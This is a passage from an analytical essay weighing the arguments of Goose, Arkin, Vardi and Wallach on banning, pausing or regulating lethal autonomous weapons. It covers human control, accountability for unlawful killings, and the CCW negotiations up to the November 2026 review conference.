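As for public conscience, the people who come to hear Goose speak are not a random sample of the public. In Austin he also cited a University of Massachusetts poll in which two-thirds of those "aware of the issue" opposed the weapons, with the strongest opposition among people with military connections. The political scientist Charli Carpenter conducted that poll in 2013. Of the 1,000 Americans surveyed, 55% were opposed and 26% in favour, so Goose's two-thirds looks like the share among people who took a side. An Ipsos poll in 28 countries, commissioned and published by campaigners in early 2021, found about six in ten opposed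 and two in ten in favour.

These polls asked about the weapons in the abstract. Michael Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, ran two survey experiments that gave Americans some context. Respondents were significantly more supportive of developing autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to use them if doing so would protect American troops.

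Opposition that weakens this easily is a poor basis for a legal ban. Goose could reply that Horowitz's scenarios introduce fear and self-interest, and that conscience is what people think before either influences them. He may be right, but then polls can't measure conscience, and he needs another way to find out what it dictates.

It also seems odd to claim that the clause already condemns the weapons while asking for "new, specific law" against them. The clause makes more sense as a reason for governments to write a treaty, which is roughly how campaigners used it against blinding lasers. The ICRAC member is franker, writing "We declared a new principle" and explaining that nobody claimed to derive the group's position, that machines must not decide to kill, from existing law.

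### Vardi's Terminator

Vardi objected that Goose's moral line is "fundamentally vague". His example is *The Terminator*, the 1984 film about a cyborg assassin. Under the open letter's definition, an autonomous weapon selects its own targets, but it was Skynet, a self-aware defence network, that selected Sarah Connor and sent the Terminator to kill her. Vardi argues that the Terminator was therefore not autonomous, and that one could view it as a "fire-and-forget" weapon, which needs no guidance after launch.

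Vardi's more serious point is that a lethal action in a real battle results from many earlier actions and decisions, some by people and some by machines. In systems this complex, he writes, it is nearly impossible to say what caused what. Goose's line, by contrast, rests on the assumption that people make every life-and-death decision today.

The film is a weaker example than it looks, because Vardi's conclusion depends on considering the robot alone. No human chose Sarah Connor as the target, so Skynet and the Terminator together are plainly an autonomous weapon.

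The CCW's expert group has since adopted wording that would include both. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the group's report of 4 September 2026 describes such a system as at least one weapon combined with other technology, the parts "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Earlier drafts required "functionally integrated" components, which would have left out, for example, a weather station that sends a missile battery useful but inessential data. The broader wording covers Skynet, but it is still vague about where a weapon system ends. Aurel Sari, who wrote the article, points out that in a network of sensors, computers and weapons, the component that finds a target and the component that confirms it may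 change from one attack to the next, so nobody can necessarily say in advance which combination counts as the weapon.

Still, many workable rules have vague edges. The ICRAC member says that every bright red line has a broad grey zone around it and that its exact position may be somewhat arbitrary, but "what is important is to draw the line somewhere". The essay allows for automatic guns that defend ships against incoming missiles, provided people supervise them continuously and switch them on only when an attack is on its way.

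### What a person would have to control

Meaningful human control offers a better answer to Vardi, because it requires asking only whether a person made certain decisions, not untangling all the causes of a death. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic say people must control the selection and engagement of targets in each individual attack, not just the overall operation. Following Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, they describe control as covering when, where and how people use a weapon, what or whom they use it against, and the effects. A computer may have helped at twenty points along the way, as Vardi says, but a person must still have chosen the target.

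The runtime override that Arkin offers in *The Case For Banning Killer Robots* gives people much less control than Goose wants. Goose's rule requires a person to decide on an attack before it happens, whereas a robot with an override attacks unless a person intervenes. The ICRAC essay notes that people in this supervisory role have often failed to abort attacks, with deadly results. An override is little help to someone who has two seconds to react or no reason to suspect that the machine is wrong.

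The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, in both its 2012 and January 2023 versions, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that this means broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control. A commander who carefully considers where to release an autonomous weapon, and then lets it find its own targets, could satisfy the directive, but Goose would still object.

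The same disagreement ran through the CCW's final session on its 2026 report. Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news weekly, explains the terms "human judgement" and "human control" as Pakistan had proposed them. Human judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Human control means being able to act on that judgement by starting or stopping an attack, or by changing its method or target. Judgement is of little use without control, because a commander may realise that an attack has become unlawful but be unable to call it off.

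The draft of June 2026 required "human judgement and control". Some states wanted "control and human judgement" instead, which would mean the control no longer had to be human. Human Rights Watch (2026) strongly recommended attaching "human" to both nouns. An automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that, with a day and a half left, the chair moved the paragraphs on the human role into an informal evening session. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye afterwards put on record its understanding that the references to "control and human judgment" set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct human control.

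Hankyoreh 21 reports that the states also dropped several safeguards. One would have stopped a system from materially changing its targets or mission limits without a person's action or approval. Another would have limited how many engagements a system could carry out by itself. These safeguards were more precise than any of the competing phrases and would have better answered Vardi's complaint about vagueness.

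### Who answers for an unlawful killing?

Goose thinks it could be difficult to hold the operator, the superior officer, the programmer or the manufacturer to account when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully. Hankyoreh 21 gives the example of a weapon that engineers train to recognise fighters with rifles, but that learns to recognise people holding long, thin objects. It then kills a civilian walking on crutches.

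Prosecuting the weapon itself would serve no purpose. Human Rights Watch points out that a crime normally requires a guilty mental state as well as an act, and that a machine can neither form an intention nor suffer punishment.

The operator switched the weapon on but did not choose the victim. Human Rights Watch argues that an operator is directly guilty only if they deployed the weapon to commit a crime, and this operator expected it to attack fighters.

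The commander might be liable under command responsibility, which applies to superiors who knew or should have known of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. But if the machine has no criminal intent, it has committed no crime. The commander may also have had no reason to expect the mistake, and no way to stop it if the radio link had failed.

The same reasoning rules out criminal liability for the programmer, who made an error without intending harm. The victim's family could try a civil suit, but they would need money and expert witnesses, and would probably be suing in a foreign country.

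The manufacturer may be immune. According to Human Rights Watch, US law protects military contractors if they followed the government's specifications and did not deliberately mislead it, and also protects them from claims over wartime acts. Sovereign immunity generally shields the government too. A no-fault scheme could compensate the family without proof of a defect, but it would not hold anyone responsible.

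The best reply to this comes from the ICRAC essay, even though its author opposes the weapons. A commander who knows a weapon's limitations can accept responsibility for a calculated risk, much as commanders do when they send soldiers who may misjudge a situation. In the crutches case, investigators would look at what testing had revealed and what the commander knew of it. A commander who had seen the weapon mistake crutches for rifles and still sent it into a town would bear serious blame.

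If a frightened soldier had honestly mistaken the crutches for a rifle, quite possibly nobody would go to prison either. The gap is therefore smaller than Human Rights Watch makes it sound. It is widest when a machine does something that nobody could have foreseen and that would be an obvious war crime if a soldier did it, such as shooting people who have clearly surrendered.

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic would close the gap by making meaningful human control a legal requirement. A commander who used a weapon without it would then be criminally liable even if the weapon harmed nobody unlawfully. This would probably work, but it also shows that the gap comes from present law and that a ban is not the only way to close it. Governments could instead hold commanders responsible for whatever an autonomous weapon does after they release it. That would be hard on a commander who took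 every reasonable care, and it might make officers reluctant to use the weapons at all, though Goose would presumably accept that reluctance.

All of these solutions depend on evidence of what went wrong. The June draft required the weapons' workings to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Russia, India and Israel objected that some of these terms were unclear, and none of the four appears in the final report. For the family of the man on crutches, traceability might well matter more than the doctrine of command responsibility, because without records nobody could show what the weapon had mistaken him for.

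### What researchers owe

Both essays end by addressing AI researchers. Goose wants them to help obtain a ban and design an effective one. He had some grounds for hope. More than 270 engineers and scientists had signed a statement supporting a ban in October 2013, and Clearpath, a Canadian robotics company, had promised not to work on fully autonomous weapons. Stuart Russell had also told the diplomats in Geneva that several professional associations were moving towards votes on the subject.

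Arkin doubts that researchers can avoid responsibility for military uses of their work. He says that if the work is any good, "someone somewhere someday will put it to work in a military system", and that refusing particular funding does not absolve them. He suggests that those who object on grounds of conscience should perhaps leave AI altogether. Vardi's example of the internet, which grew out of a network funded by the US Defense Department, supports the factual part of Arkin's argument.

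A researcher who improves image recognition for hospitals and later finds it in a missile has contributed to the missile, but surely doesn't bear the same moral responsibility as someone who trained the missile's software to find soldiers. Goose's proposal reflects this difference because it doesn't restrict general AI research. But Arkin is right that researchers who turn down military grants are still responsible for the foreseeable uses of their work.

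In his letter to the magazine, Østvold offered the ACM's code of ethics as a way out of Vardi's "philosophical logjam". He cited its first two imperatives, "Contribute to society and human well-being" and "Avoid harm to others", and asked members to consider whether they should work on weapons of any kind. But Arkin could cite both imperatives too, since he wants to build robots to reduce harm to civilians. The ACM revised the code in 2018, and it now requires those responsible for a system that intentionally causes harm to ensure that the harm is ethically justified. Goose and Arkin disagree about whether the harm done by autonomous weapons can meet that requirement.

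In February 2026, the US Department of War (the Pentagon) demanded that the AI company Anthropic let the military use its Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In response, the government ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products and moved to label it a risk to the military's supply chain.

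Anthropic's reasons were closer to Arkin's than to Goose's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that today's AI systems were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He offered to work with the department on making them more reliable. On that reasoning, Anthropic would refuse only until the technology improved, whereas Goose would object even to a perfectly reliable weapon.

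## Ban, moratorium or regulation

Anthropic's position is roughly the moratorium that Arkin asked governments for in 2015. That moratorium and Goose's ban would have much the same effect until a government claimed that its weapons were now good enough. Goose's treaty would still forbid them, while Arkin would consider the evidence.

### Goose's reasons for acting first

Goose's security worries in Communications of the ACM are that killer robots could set off an arms race, spread to repressive governments and armed groups, and make leaders more willing to start wars because fewer of their own soldiers would be at risk. A treaty would let rival countries stay out of the arms race together.

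The point about starting wars also applies to remotely piloted drones, which Goose would leave legal, so it supports his ban only to the extent that autonomy lets an army send out far more machines than it has pilots. The problem with the point about armed groups is that they don't sign treaties. Goose answers that legal weapons get mass-produced and then spread. A ban could plausibly stop arms companies from selling autonomous weapons openly, but not stop someone from putting target-recognition software on a hobby drone. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which wants a treaty, says in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that individuals and criminal groups can already easily buy or even build autonomous weapons.

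Goose then appeals to the precautionary principle, under which governments may act against a serious danger without waiting for scientific certainty. Arkin could apply the same principle to the civilians whom soldiers kill now, since nobody can rule out that a ban would lead to more deaths. A better argument for Goose's position is that governments can repeal a treaty but can't recall a weapon that has spread around the world. This is a good reason to act early but not yet a reason for a permanent ban, because a moratorium would also hold the weapons back while it lasted.

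His case for a ban in particular therefore depends mostly on stigma. He says a treaty outlawing a weapon makes even countries outside it comply with the main provisions, for fear of condemnation. A weapon is harder to stigmatise if governments have said they may approve it in a few years. He also rejects limited-use rules, because an army that may lawfully use the weapons in one place will be tempted to use them elsewhere "during the heat of battle or in dire circumstances".

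### What Arkin's moratorium would stop

Arkin replies in *The Case For Banning Killer Robots* that a ban is "at the very least premature", partly because governments haven't agreed on what they would be banning. He would rather regulate the weapons' use, so the moratorium he supports would give way to a "careful, graded introduction" if the research succeeds.

Arkin was right that the definitions were unsettled. CNAS (2015), a Washington think tank, noted after that April's meeting in Geneva that some participants counted existing systems as autonomous weapons, while Britain argued that such weapons "do not and may never" exist. The CCW's experts took until September 2026 to settle on wording. But a moratorium also needs a definition, because governments have to know what they are halting, so vagueness is as much a reason to delay a moratorium as to delay a ban.

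Arkin's other condition is that someone determines whether the weapons can reduce civilian deaths. He doesn't say who would decide, or what result would be good enough.

Arkin's proposal also contains a conflict. He supports a moratorium on "development and deployment", yet he calls for a "robust research agenda" and warns against ending that research early. Testing whether a robot can clear a room without shooting a hostage requires building one, which most people would call development. A moratorium that forbids such prototypes would be a ban in practice, because nobody could produce the evidence needed to lift it. If prototypes are permitted, a country could finish its weapon during the moratorium and start mass production the day it ended. Arkin presumably means to allow laboratory work and stop weapons programmes, but he doesn't say how to distinguish them.

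Goose draws this line more clearly by asking whether the technology has any other use and what its makers intend it for. Image recognition would remain legal, but Arkin's ethical governor probably would not, since his laboratory designed it for robots that choose when to fire. The same software would become legal if its designers meant it to block a soldier's unlawful shot, as Østvold suggested. Developers could easily evade a rule based on intention by relabelling their projects, though the rule would at least keep most universities and companies from advertising such work.

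### A sentry at the fence

A gun like the Korean sentry robot, placed on a fenced military frontier, normally alerts a soldier, who decides whether to shoot. But a switch puts it into automatic mode, in which it fires by itself.

For limited-use regulation, *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a comment in the Yale Law Journal, offers a model based on the CCW's amended landmine protocol. That protocol lets armies use long-lived antipersonnel mines if they mark, fence and guard the minefield to keep civilians out. Applied to the sentry, the four approaches give these results:

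| | Developing the automatic mode | Switching it on at the fence | Moving the gun to a town checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose's ban | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Arkin's moratorium | Unclear | Illegal until the conditions are met | Illegal, and probably unacceptable to Arkin afterwards |
| Limited-use regulation | Legal | Legal if guards keep civilians out | Illegal |
| The open letter's ban | Probably legal | Probably legal, as a defensive weapon | Depends on the meaning of "offensive" |

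All four would permit the gun without the switch to automatic mode. They differ most over using that mode at the fence, where a mistake is least likely to kill a civilian and Goose's ban looks harshest. Goose would answer that the gun won't stay there, because an army retreating from the frontier could bolt it to a lorry and set it up in the next town, still in automatic mode.

The letter's word "offensive" is a poor test here, because an army that captures a town and rings it with sentries will call them defensive. Russell later used a better one in Issues in Science and Technology's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, where he leaves out anti-missile systems because they target missiles, not people. Frank Sauer, a political scientist, similarly suggests in the Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* that a ban might reasonably exempt systems that protect people by hitting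 only incoming munitions. Neither test would exempt the sentry, however defensive its purpose, because it shoots people.

### Wallach's obstacles and the 2019 roadmap

Wendell Wallach, an ethicist who had long supported a ban, explained in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Communications of the ACM, 2017) why it would be difficult to get one. His main point is that lethal autonomy is a feature engineers can add to almost any weapon, not a weapon in itself. The difference between a permitted robot and a forbidden one may be a switch or a few lines of code, which a government could remove before an inspection and restore afterwards. This weakens Goose's arms-race argument, because a treaty gives rivals a reason to hold back only if each has some confidence that the others are holding back too.

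Even a machine with very little intelligence can complicate the definition. Wallach imagines a four-legged robot that carries explosives to a military outpost by satellite navigation. While the robot walks, the outpost becomes a makeshift hospital. A strict standard of human control would require somebody to check the site again before the explosion. But a cruise missile's target may also change after launch, and governments won't accept a definition that outlaws their cruise missiles.

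Wallach would start with the principle that machines should not make life-and-death decisions about people, and argue about the marginal cases later. He would begin the campaign for a broad ban with weapons almost nobody wants, such as autonomous systems that can launch nuclear warheads. The ban would have exceptions for missile defence, and governments could add others, perhaps for robots that protect refugees. Whoever wanted an exception would have to show that the weapon was controllable and accept responsibility for it.

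This kind of ban is fairly close to Arkin's moratorium, but it spells out the burden of proof. The weapons stay illegal until a government makes a good case for a particular use. Wallach expected countries to break such a ban more often than the bans on chemical and biological weapons, but he still thought it worth having because it would slow the arms race and justify punishing offenders.

Arkin reached a compromise with some of the ban's supporters in *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation* (2019), which he wrote with Russell and Walsh, who had announced the open letter, and with Leslie Kaelbling, Dorsa Sadigh, Paul Scharre and Bart Selman. They proposed that governments consider a five-year, renewable moratorium on developing, deploying, transferring and using autonomous weapons that kill people on foot. Weapons aimed at vehicles or equipment would stay legal. So would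 research into reducing harm to civilians, which deals with much of the conflict in Arkin's 2015 proposal. Possible exceptions included fixed defences for occupied bases under human supervision, so the sentry might be allowed if a soldier supervised it. The rest of the roadmap covered principles for human involvement, safeguards against accidental escalation, and ways to keep the weapons from terrorists and criminals.

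A moratorium with a fixed term avoids the question of who decides when Arkin's conditions have been met. But it ends unless governments renew it, so if the CCW had adopted one, a single member could have ended it by refusing. A ban would have stayed in force for every country that didn't leave. That seems a stronger argument for a ban than most of those Goose gives.

### Blinding lasers and landmines

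Goose's best precedent for a ban, the CCW protocol on blinding lasers, took about nine years. Sweden and Switzerland raised the idea of outlawing the weapons in 1986, and the Red Cross then brought experts together to study the injuries. The United States, which was developing laser weapons, opposed a ban at first. In September 1995 the Pentagon adopted a policy against lasers designed to blind people permanently, and the CCW's members agreed on the protocol the next month. According to Goose, governments came to see that their armies would be better off if nobody had the weapons than if everybody did.

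The protocol on blinding lasers shows that a preemptive ban is possible, even by consensus. But it is much narrower than the ban Goose wants. It forbids using or transferring lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, and does not forbid developing or producing them. Armies could also keep their laser rangefinders and target designators, and most didn't need the weapon they gave up.

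Autonomy is more useful to armies than blinding lasers are, since it lets a drone keep working when the enemy jams its radio link. Its use is also harder to detect. A doctor can examine a blinded soldier, but the wreckage of a drone may look the same whether a person or a program picked the target. Wallach also argues that the use of autonomy would be hard to prove, and adds that armies are likely to hide it.

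Landmines are a better test of stigma, because armies did find them useful. The CCW failed to ban antipersonnel mines in the 1990s, so a group of governments wrote a separate treaty that did. The United States, Russia and China never joined, yet by 2017 the United States had promised to follow most of the treaty's terms, as Goose's theory predicts. Later events fit the theory less well. The United States sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty. All five border Russia, which had used mines heavily in its invasion of Ukraine.

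More than 150 countries stayed in, so the stigma hasn't disappeared. But these five had accepted the ban for years and dropped it when they feared invasion by a neighbour that had never accepted it. Those are the "dire circumstances" in which Goose expects limited-use rules to fail, and bans can evidently fail in them too. Autonomous weapons would be most tempting to the same kind of country, a small one facing a larger army.

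### The weapons since 2015

The proposed ban was not quite as preemptive as its supporters said, because Israel's Harpy drone was already in service in 2015. The Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* says the Harpy can circle for several hours looking for enemy radars to destroy. It targets equipment, not people, although radars often have crews.

In April 2015 no government had admitted to pursuing fully autonomous weapons. *Kill the idea of “killer robots” before they kill us* (Rohrlich, 2019) cited a finding by the Dutch peace group Pax that seven countries were developing them: the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and South Korea. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones, which could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish whether the drones had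 chosen their own targets or killed anyone, which illustrates Wallach's worry about proof.

By November 2026, activists were saying that drones able to strike independently had been used in a few cases, but not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). NPR describes the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous, with people still in control "for now". Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026) reports that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October.

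Goose was largely right that armies would keep adding autonomy if nothing stopped them. He was too pessimistic about the speed, at least for weapons that choose people as targets. After eleven years without a treaty, these weapons have not spread worldwide as he feared, though cheap drones now in mass production could let them spread quickly. Nor have armies introduced autonomy carefully and in stages, as Arkin wanted. They are adding it to drones during wars, and no international body first checks whether it spares civilians.

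The campaigners have changed their demand since 2015. The coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, calls in *RevCon Press release Sat 21st* for "new international law to ensure human control over force". This law would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control, and regulate the others. The proposal is less simple than Goose's and accepts part of Arkin's case for regulation, but it keeps a permanent ban on the weapons Goose most wanted prohibited.

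### From Geneva to Geneva

Goose correctly predicted in December 2015 that talks at the CCW would continue. He also predicted that a ban was achievable, but none has been achieved so far. By the end of 2016, 19 countries had called for one. Wallach reports that even the United States said publicly it would support a ban if the members wanted it, while the main military powers made clear in private that they did not. By November 2019, 30 countries had called for a ban, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities CCW November 2019* (2020), but the experts had met for only seven days that year. Russell (2022) writes that in 2021 the United States asked for a non-binding code of conduct instead.

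In 2023 the members told their expert group to draft elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 42 countries ready to negotiate from the draft in September 2025 and more than 70 a year later. These countries were willing to negotiate rules, a weaker commitment than supporting Goose's ban.

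Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that in October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a new protocol. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable, with a draft protocol by 2028. The CCW's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November to decide the matter.

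The Red Cross, backed by the UN secretary-general and the Pope, wanted binding rules within a year. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the delegates carried on informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Stanciuc relays a Politico report in which EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol.

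Most countries at the conference supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but under the consensus rule they couldn't outvote the others. Løvold, who writes for a newsletter from the advocacy group Lex International, says they made concessions to keep Russia and the United States in the agreement. The "protocol" became an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, under the text, members would still negotiate "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected, and by 3:30 a.m. that phrase was gone and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

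The members finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and the experts are to report back in 2028. They did not commit to binding rules, which any member can block again in 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the secretary-general had hoped for a binding deal in 2026.

Even without Russia's veto, the United States or another reluctant government could have objected. Løvold concludes that countries serious about binding rules must now look outside the CCW, as the opponents of landmines did. They could write a much stronger treaty there, but several of the countries developing the weapons would probably not sign it. The treaty could then restrain those countries only through the stigma that Goose described.
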